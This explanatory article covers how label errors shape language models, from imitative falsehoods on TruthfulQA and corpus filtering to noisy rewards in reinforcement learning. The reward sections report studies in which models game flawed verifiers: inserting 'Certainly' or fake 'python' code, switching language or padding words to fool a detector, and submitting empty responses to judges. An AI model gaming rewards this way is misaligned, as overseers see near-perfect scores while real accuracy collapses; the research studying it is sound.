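Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, called a corpus. The text so far is the input, and the next token is the recorded label. If a web page contains the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen", the first five words are the input and "Copenhagen" is a wrong label.

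"Copenhagen" is factually wrong, but it accurately records what the author wrote, and pretraining trains a model to predict what people write. If 3% of the sentences that begin with the same words end with "Copenhagen", a model that fits the corpus perfectly gives that word a probability of 3%.

Slips and typing errors resemble the random errors of case A, because different writers produce different wrong answers. A popular misconception resembles case B, where every white dog has the label "cat", because many writers give the same wrong answer to a question and a model can predict that answer from the question.

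### Falsehoods copied from people

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has a high probability under a model's training text. The paper contrasts imitative falsehoods with mistakes like GPT-3's answer to 1,241 × 123. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough. A model that fits its training text more closely should make fewer mistakes like this but repeat more imitative falsehoods.

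TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 explained what a mirror is, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

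The test's design accounts for part of this trend. Lin and colleagues counted evasive answers such as "No comment" as truthful, which helps small models that say little of substance. They also tested more than half of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. But larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so the questions' wording doesn't explain why they did worse on misconceptions.

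The trend has since ended. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that scores now seem to rise with size, even for models with only pretraining. The strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably performed close to human level. Chat models, which are trained further after pretraining, scored well above pretrained-only models of similar ability, so the further training seems to make models more truthful.

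Current TruthfulQA scores are hard to interpret because a model can do well without knowing the answers. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. Evans and colleagues replaced that version with one that offers two answers per question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) then built a classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations. It distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time.

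According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, this is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard in September 2026, although those models had to answer the questions. The top entry in May had only 8 billion parameters, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to the strongest models.

*HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or outdated, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence of contamination, so models may have seen the questions in training. TruthfulQA shows that the models of 2021 repeated human falsehoods, but it can't show how often today's models do.

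### Every problem solved twice

In a web corpus, nobody knows how often each true or false answer occurs, so it is hard to tell whether a model prefers the truth or just follows the majority. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided this by training small language models from scratch on generated mathematics. The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

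In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11. In the other, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem followed one false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*.

Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(falseᵢ)).

The sum covers every wrong solution the error generator could have produced for that problem, an average of 12 for random errors. The corpus contains one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, so a model that only reproduces these frequencies has a share of 50%. A higher share means the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency in the corpus would predict.

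| Parameters | Share against random errors | Pairwise test against random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model favoured the correct solution over one with random errors on 59.0% of problems. When the errors followed one rule, it showed no such preference and favoured the correct solution on 48.8%. This figure is slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. On problems where both solutions had the same length, it was 49.3%.

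The smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either version, but the measure is biased against them because they give some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training. In a related test with no wrong solutions in the corpus, the share should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% for the largest model and 64.1% for the smallest. The measure could therefore have missed a weak preference in the smaller models. On a second corpus, where each problem had either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference against random errors appeared in models with at least 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

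### Why the pairwise test overstates the preference

Researchers usually compare the correct answer with a single wrong one and count how often the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. A model with no preference for the truth might give the correct answer a probability of 50% and split the other 50% evenly among 12 possible errors, because it can't predict which one will occur. Each error then has a probability of about 4%, so the correct answer is more probable in every comparison.

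The largest model passed the pairwise test on 87.4% of problems, 37.4 points above chance. Its share was 9 points above 50%, so the pairwise test overstated the preference about fourfold.

The pairwise test shows whether the correct answer leads a particular wrong one. Such a lead allows a learner to recover from random errors. The share shows whether training favours the truth beyond this lead.

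A lead can be enough in practice. Krestnikov also had the models write solutions by always choosing the most probable next token. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a false rule. The smallest models had a similar gap, 31.1% against 20.8%, even though their share showed no sign of a preference for the truth.

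When the errors all follow one rule, the model favours whichever answer is more common in the training data. Each problem then has only one wrong solution, so comparing it with the correct one is a fair test of which the model favours. In one experiment, the smallest model favoured the false rule on 72% of problems when 60% of the training solutions followed that rule, and on 90% when 80% did.

### Claims withdrawn and an exception

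An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper claimed that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, and that the preference grows as the false rules get more complicated. Two experiments seemed to support this:

- **Several false rules.** The corpus chose one of several false rules at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise result from 47% to 79%, but the share stayed at about 48%.
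- **A longer table.** A single false rule added a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication. Lengthening the table from 1 entry to 64 raised the correct solution's share against the one wrong solution in the corpus from 55.6% to 71.8%. Its share against all the possible wrong solutions fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

In both experiments, the models had become worse at predicting which wrong solution would appear, and on the narrower measures this looked like a preference for the truth. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, along with his claims that consistent errors do better than the truth and that models of every size prefer the truth over random errors.

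The one-entry table is an exception to the main result. It always adds the same number, so it is a single consistent rule, yet the correct solution's share was above 50% at every model size. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a false rule does as well as the correct one. The one-entry rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that would matter.

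### Errors that a model can predict

Another of Krestnikov's experiments comes closest to testing the distinction between random and systematic errors. It used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. For each problem, the corpus could contain one of about 17 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov varied how that answer was chosen. For comparison, the last row of the table shows models trained with one false rule.

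| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By the sum of all numbers in the problem | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the last digits of two or three numbers (two smallest models only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
| One false rule for all problems | 49.3–50.7% |

When the sum of all the numbers completely determined the wrong answer, none of the models learned the pattern, so the result was about the same as with random errors. The models partly learned a pattern based on a single digit, and in that case the correct answer lost its advantage. The effect apparently depends on whether the model can predict the error, not on whether a rule produced it.

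At 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still almost twice as probable as the wrong answer used in the corpus, and the rest of the probability was on other wrong answers. A share below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the models favored the corpus's wrong answer. The lower share may only reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic. The corpora also contained different problems, which could account for some of the difference in results.

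These results come from a preprint by a single author, and even the largest model is small by current standards. Nearly all the evidence is from generated mathematics. In one test with ordinary text, Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs favoured the true version in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

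### Better than every teacher

If errors are scattered, a model can do better than all the people whose work it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model on chess games between players rated up to 1000 and another on games between players rated up to 1300. Both models played at a level of about 1500.

They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses from its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it predicts. As the temperature approaches 0, it picks the most probable move more often.

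Suppose the players in the training data find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among ten worse moves, so that each worse move has a probability of 6%. At a temperature of 1, a model that fits these data perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time, like the players. At a temperature near 0, it almost always plays the best move. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the players.

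They proved that a perfectly fitted model can't beat the best player in its data at a temperature of 1, because its average result is the average of the players' results. At a low temperature, it beats the best player if and only if the most common choices do better on average than that player. (The proof assumes unlimited data and that every player is equally likely to face each position.)

The method fails when players make the same mistakes, just as voting failed on white dogs in the mixed case. If 55% of players make a particular mistake, a model at a temperature near 0 makes it almost every time. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 in their main test, so GPT-3's answers about broken mirrors were also something like a majority vote.

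A third chess model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't exceed their level. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves and suggest that there was too little for a vote to correct the players' errors. The researchers could measure variety only in positions that occurred often, mostly in the opening and endgame, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this averaging "skill denoising". It distinguishes skill denoising from two other ways a model can outperform the sources of its data, skill selection and skill generalization, and reports that diverse training data helps.

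### What corpus filters measure

Developers usually filter web text heavily before pretraining. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several standard filters to a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest combination kept only 2.1% of the text. None of the common types of filter checks facts:

| Filter | What it measures | Why a widespread falsehood can pass |
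|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Language, repetition and the presence of common words | The page is in normal English |
| Deduplication | Whether two documents are nearly identical | Many people state the falsehood in their own words |
| Perplexity | How improbable the text is under a language model | A familiar falsehood is probable |
| Quality classifier | How closely the text resembles examples of good writing | A false article can be well written |

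Deduplication removes extra copies of a hoax that websites repeat word for word, but it also removes extra copies of correct passages that many sites share, such as encyclopedia entries.

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) describes filters that flag text with abnormally high perplexity. Such filtering is small-loss selection applied to documents, so it keeps imitative falsehoods, which by definition have a high probability.

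Even an unusual falsehood hardly changes the perplexity of a long document. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Copenhagen" a probability of 0.001, replacing "Paris" with "Copenhagen" adds 6.8 to the loss on that token. In a document of 500 tokens, the average loss rises by 0.014, so the perplexity rises by 1.4%.

Filtering out false text helps only if a filter discards false statements more readily than true ones. Let *p* be the share of correct statements among the documents that answer some question, and suppose the filter keeps a share *a* of the correct ones and *b* of the false ones. The correct share afterwards is

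*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

This is higher than *p* only if *b* is smaller than *a*. Mohri and colleagues derived the same condition for a simplified model that answers according to the most similar training examples. A filter based only on style has *a* ≈ *b*, so removing 98% of the text would leave the proportions unchanged. If the false pages are better written than the true ones, such a filter increases the proportion of false pages.

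Turning a majority of false statements into a majority of correct ones is harder still, because *b*/*a* has to be below *p*/(1 − *p*). If 40% of the statements are correct, the filter has to keep false ones less than two thirds as often as correct ones.

### Does scale help?

Larger models cope well with junk text. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. With at least 330 million parameters and enough training, the models did best on the unfiltered sample, as measured by their loss on cleaner text. Adding documents with their words in random order even improved the results in most cases. (For the whole archive, Mohri and colleagues estimate that skipping the filters would pay off only with about 2,000 times the computation of the largest training runs they cite.)

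Experiments with scrambled documents suggest that a large model can process junk separately from normal text, but only if something in the text shows that it is junk. Models trained with scrambled documents lost their advantage at the first word of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the words are in random order. A false sentence in a well-written article may contain no sign that it is false.

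Mohri and colleagues therefore expect false statements to do more harm than junk, and expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages give that answer. They didn't train models to test this, but they checked how often web pages contradict the correct answers to exam questions in four subjects, using a keyword search to find pages and GPT-5 mini to judge them. On average, 2.0 to 5.9 pages supported the correct answer and at most 0.23 contradicted it. This is reassuring for facts about astronomy or genetics, but the check didn't cover popular misconceptions, where the majority is more likely to be wrong.

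Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are better at rejecting falsehoods in their training data. In Krestnikov's experiments, models did not favor the truth over a consistent false rule, even at 3.08 billion parameters. But on TruthfulQA, larger models now do better. One possible reason is that real text contains clues that Krestnikov's problems lacked. Some pages describe a belief as a myth, and careful sources differ in style from careless ones. A larger model may be better at learning which kinds of source make which claims, and later training can then teach it to answer like the careful ones. This wouldn't help with errors that careful sources also make.

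### Filtering and correcting for truth

Developers can check facts directly, at least in the smaller datasets they use after pretraining. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) breaks training texts into individual claims and removes those that fail a check against either outside documents or the model's own estimate of what is true. It reports that using the model's own estimate can make the model's later answers more accurate. But a model that learned a falsehood in pretraining will probably rate claims that repeat it as true, just as a cleaning model trained on case B accepts the label "cat" for white dogs.

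Adding correct text later may not undo all the damage from false text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested models trained on false documents, using direct questions and a game about capital cities. Truthful corrections restored the right answers to factual questions, but not the game decisions that depended on those facts.

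## What happens when the wrong labels are rewards?

Random errors in rewards mostly slow a language model's training, but systematic errors can halt its progress or undo what it has learned. The model writes the answers that are rewarded, so training can make it write more of the answers that are rewarded by mistake.

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a model writes several answers to each problem, and the verifier marks each one right or wrong. The verifier may be a program that compares answers with a key, a set of software tests or another model. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the answers marked right, so each mark is both a label and a reward.

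In a fixed dataset, an error affects the same share of inputs throughout training, as with the white dogs that make up 5% of the photographs in case B. When a model is rewarded for its own answers, that share can change. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, and 5% of the model's answers contain it at first. Those answers are all rewarded, so the phrase becomes more common and may eventually appear in every answer. Training can also steer a model away from an error. If the verifier rejects correct answers in one format, the model can learn to use another.

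### How much of the signal survives random errors

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers it accepts and *b* the share of correct answers it rejects. If the errors are random, these rates are the same for every answer, whatever it looks like. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − *b* and a wrong one earns *a*, so the correct answer's lead is

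*J* = (1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. It has the same form as 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, the slope that determines whether a learner can recover from class-dependent errors. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones has a *J* of 0.6, so the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers is 60% of what it would be with an error-free verifier.

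GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each answer with a group of answers to the same problem. It calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. On average, the advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by *J*/σ.

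Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to work out how the probability *p* of a wrong answer changes during training. In the simplest version, with one kind of correct answer, one kind of wrong answer and large groups,

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate. If *J* is positive, *p* falls towards 0. If *J* is negative, it rises towards 1, and if *J* is 0, the rewards push it in neither direction. (A model that never solves a problem can't improve on it at all, because it produces no correct answers to reward.)

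So random errors should change only the speed of learning as long as *J* is positive. If a verifier reverses 40% of its marks at random, *J* is 0.2, and a model that solves a problem half the time improves at a fifth of the normal speed.

### Random errors in practice

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They reversed the verifier's marks at random, at different rates for correct and wrong programs, and measured accuracy on other problems after a fixed amount of training. The model's accuracy started at about 12.8%.

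| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at *J* = 0 matches the theory well. The experiment gives less support to the claim that accuracy ends up the same for every positive *J*, because training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisier runs were still less accurate.

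Of the two verifiers with a *J* of 0.3, the one with only false positives did more harm than the one with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their theory of late training, but that theory predicts the opposite, since errors should disappear faster when there are no false negatives. The equation does fit the result early in training, because σ is smaller with only false negatives. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the model learns about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives. With groups of eight answers, as in the experiment, the calculated factor is about 1.25. Learning becomes faster with the false positives once the model solves the problem more than half the time, which was rare in this experiment.

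Random errors can also lower the model's final accuracy. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and training settles where that penalty balances the rewards. Rad and colleagues show that this point depends on *J*. Random errors weaken the rewards, so the model stays closer to where it started, however long it trains.

The best-known result in favour of noisy rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems earned a reward and every correct answer earned none. With 40% of problems reversed, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for correct rewards. At 50%, where *J* is 0, training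 failed.

But most of that rise didn't require correct rewards. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers, and accuracy peaked at 70.21% before falling. They conclude that the model had learned to reason before this training and mainly needed to adopt a useful style. A model without that background may do much worse. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers, report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though *J* was still 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

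The benchmark may also overstate the ability of Qwen models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In another, that model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. This suggests that the Qwen model's training data included the problems.

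Studies disagree on whether reward errors do more harm when they affect the whole group of answers to a question or only single answers. Lv and colleagues argue that reversing rewards for single answers only makes the signal sparser. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming problems that found the opposite. In that study, reversing 10% of single rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered it by less than 2.

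### Delay, plateau or collapse

All of these errors were random, so a model couldn't learn to cause or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave verifiers systematic errors instead. The model had to add and subtract several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such answers exactly, so the researchers could measure the model's true accuracy while training it on flawed rewards.

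They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, a model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. The table gives the share of 500 separate test problems that the models solved after training, with one attempt at each.

| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
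| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that don't use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the correct number | 66.9% | 50.8% |
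| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three harmful outcomes. In a delay, true accuracy lags behind that of normal training but ends up about the same. In a plateau, it improves and then stops short. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero.

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, but some of OLMo's losses were more serious than the word "delay" suggests. Rejecting a random half of its correct answers left it 13.5 points lower at the end of training, and it may or may not have caught up later.

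The models learned to avoid the systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language-detection program. Both then improved at arithmetic. If a verifier rejects every answer to a whole category of problems, however, a model can't avoid the false negatives and gets no useful rewards in that category.

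Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, because the model had learned to get close to the right number and earned no extra reward for getting it exactly right. If all four answers to a problem earn the same reward, none has an advantage, so the model stops learning.

The word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models put it at the start of mostly sound calculations, and once every answer contained it, correct answers no longer received higher rewards than wrong ones. The models still kept much of their ability. With 16 attempts per problem, Qwen solved 90.0% of the test problems, almost the same as the 91.0% it solved after training with a perfect verifier.

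When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the models learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. Very few answers contained the word before training, so the initial false-positive rate was very low and *J* was close to 1. A verifier that accepted a random half of all wrong answers had a *J* of 0.5, yet Qwen reached 82.2% with it and 0.6% with the "python" verifier.

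These patterns held when Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments with different random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But the effect of a verifier's errors can depend on the model. A third model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it, but it collapsed at most of the tolerances tested when the verifier accepted approximate answers.

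### Why some phrases do more harm than others

A rewarded phrase brings a way of answering with it, and that way may be better or worse than the model's usual one. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a phrase *t*:

*C*(*t*) = (1/|*S*ₜ|) Σ *A*\*(*y*), summed over the answers *y* in *S*ₜ,

where *S*ₜ is the set of answers that contain the phrase and *A*\* is the advantage each answer would have under a perfect verifier. If two of four answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in both correct answers and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A phrase that appears only in a wrong answer has −1.

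They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
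| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Rewarding phrases that tended to accompany correct answers led to plateaus, even if the phrases were fairly rare at first, because rewards for correct answers also made the phrases more common. Rewarding phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers led to collapse if the phrases were common. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. Rare phrases of this kind tended to disappear before the model learned to exploit them, and training went almost normally.

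Initial frequency matters because the two ways to earn a reward compete. An answer with the phrase always earns one, while an honest attempt earns one only if it is correct. This probably also explains the results when the verifier accepted "python" only some of the time. Training was much slower at 80% but didn't collapse completely, and it was almost normal at 50%. Once a model solves more than half of the problems honestly, doing the arithmetic earns more rewards than a trick that works half the time.

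### A smaller loophole that does more harm

A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers can do more damage to training. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted errors in only one direction. If the correct answer is 100 and the tolerance is 10%, the original verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, and the new one accepts only 100 to 110.

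The new verifier accepts only some of the wrong answers that the old one did, so its false-positive rate before training is lower. Yet the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. Training again raised the false-positive rate to almost 100%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided tolerance pushes a model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

The position of the correct answer makes this plausible. With a tolerance on both sides, 100 is in the middle of the accepted range, so a model that makes small mistakes does best by aiming for it. With a one-sided tolerance, 100 is at the edge and a small mistake in the wrong direction loses the reward, so aiming for 105 is safer.

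Choosing a verifier by testing it on a fixed set of answers is a problem because the test measures its errors on the answers a model writes now, and training changes those answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a case outside reinforcement learning in which a model that checked answers without an answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### Occasional correct rewards

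A correct verifier may be too expensive to use all the time, so Egashira and colleagues tried using one at regular intervals. In the runs that had reached a plateau, a correct verifier at every tenth step prevented most of the performance loss, although training took longer. In the run that had collapsed, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a correct verifier at every second step.

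In most cases, the models kept the habit that the flawed verifier rewarded and combined it with correct arithmetic. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the steps with correct rewards. A developer watching the flawed verifier's scores would see near-perfect results throughout.

These experiments used one kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers planted the errors. The results show what systematic errors can do under controlled conditions, but not how often ordinary verifiers' errors lead to collapse.

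### Wrong answers in the key

Even a verifier that compares answers perfectly gives wrong rewards if its answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this case and rejected the view that training tolerates noisy data. Earlier researchers had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a key made up entirely of the model's own wrong answers and reported a loss of less than 5 points on MATH-500.

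Zhu and Kang found that many of these "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, of which the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had treated two equal expressions as different. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, manual checks and a second model as a judge to find these cases. After they removed 16.4% of the data, the loss on MATH-500 was 9.0 points. Averaged over several benchmarks, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers in the key were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

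When every answer in the key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so *b* is 1 and *J* equals −*a*, which is negative. The theory for random errors would predict a collapse. However, with one attempt at each problem, the model did slightly better than before training, but no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Only a boxed answer can match the key, so training probably taught the model the format. With several attempts at each problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

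The model also earned 149% more reward from the wrong key than from the correct one. The wrong key contained mistakes the model already tended to make, so the model matched them easily and training reinforced them. When Zhu and Kang filled the key with random numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. With such a key, the verifier rejects practically every correct answer and rewards only wrong guesses that happen to match, which is different from making random errors in the marks.

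Zhu and Kang object that Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, whereas real verifiers usually apply fixed rules. Gupta and Joshi also attribute the conflict to the different kinds of error. The measurements are closer than the titles suggest. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points. Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO, some designed for noisy rewards, with half the answer key wrong. All five scored more than 3 points below ordinary GRPO with a correct key. The two papers used different models and algorithms, so the comparison is rough.

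A wrong key also corrupts fewer rewards than a reversal, because on an affected question it rewards only one wrong answer, while a reversal rewards all of them. The losses were still similar, which suggests that an error does more harm when it consistently favours a mistake the model already makes. One of the five variants corrects rewards for a known error rate. It didn't help even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate, presumably because it assumes that errors are random.

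The evidence on ordinary human mistakes comes from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions, and tested them on a benchmark with corrected answers. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version. This is strong evidence that the errors matter, but Zhu and Kang didn't compare them with random errors at the same rate, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the errors' pattern.

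### Models as judges

Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while models that judge answers tend to accept too many wrong ones. In one comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *J*, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was 0.90 for the program and 0.50 for the language model.

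The difference in *J* understates the risk, because a model in training can learn to trigger a judge's false positives. Some judges accept responses that contain no real answer. In one study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty responses. Larger judges aren't reliably safer, and a panel of judges helps less if its members share the same weakness.

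Many naturally occurring false positives are harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with software tests that accepted some wrong programs. The tests inflated the rewards during training but didn't reduce accuracy on other problems, and the false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. The model apparently never learned to produce them reliably.

### Consistent biases in human preferences

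Open-ended tasks such as giving advice usually have no answer key, so developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and use its scores as rewards. If people tend to favour longer answers, or answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to give those answers higher scores.

Choosing a less accurate answer for its length is a label error only if the instructions ask for the more accurate one.

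Suppose people choose the more accurate answer 90% of the time when it is longer, but only 45% when it is shorter. If both cases are equally common, 67.5% of the labels are correct. A reward model that always scores the longer answer higher matches 72.5% of the labels, while one that always scores the more accurate answer higher matches only 67.5%. A developer who compared the two on held-out preferences would choose the one that rewards length, and a language model could raise its score by writing more.

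Reward models with quite different accuracy can produce similar results. Lv and colleagues trained several on a public collection of human preferences and used each to train Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers. The reward model that matched 85% of held-out preferences led to only slightly better answers than one that matched 75%, with a net advantage of 4%. One that matched 65% led to much worse answers. But these percentages measure agreement with people's choices, so a bias those people share would count as accuracy.

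In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers planted eight biases in a model that scored answers. The model trained on those scores learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. It took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task. In another study, a model trained on scores for its reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when the researchers changed only the wording of its answers, so style accounted for much of the gain.

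If the arithmetic experiments are a guide, biases towards length and agreement are more likely to cause a plateau than a collapse. Longer answers are often more complete, and agreeing with a user is correct whenever the user is right, so both habits probably have a positive conditional advantage on many tasks. The model would still answer most questions well, and its mistakes would be concentrated where a short answer is better or the user is wrong.

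## What does find and correct systematic errors?

Finding a systematic error requires information from outside the labelling process. This can come from a reviewer with written criteria, a record of who labelled what, a total known from another source, or a small set of trusted labels. None of these helps if it has the same mistake as the labels.

### Checking a random sample

A reviewer can draw examples at random and compare each label with written criteria. If a share *p* of the labels is wrong, the chance of meeting at least one wrong label in *n* checks is

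1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

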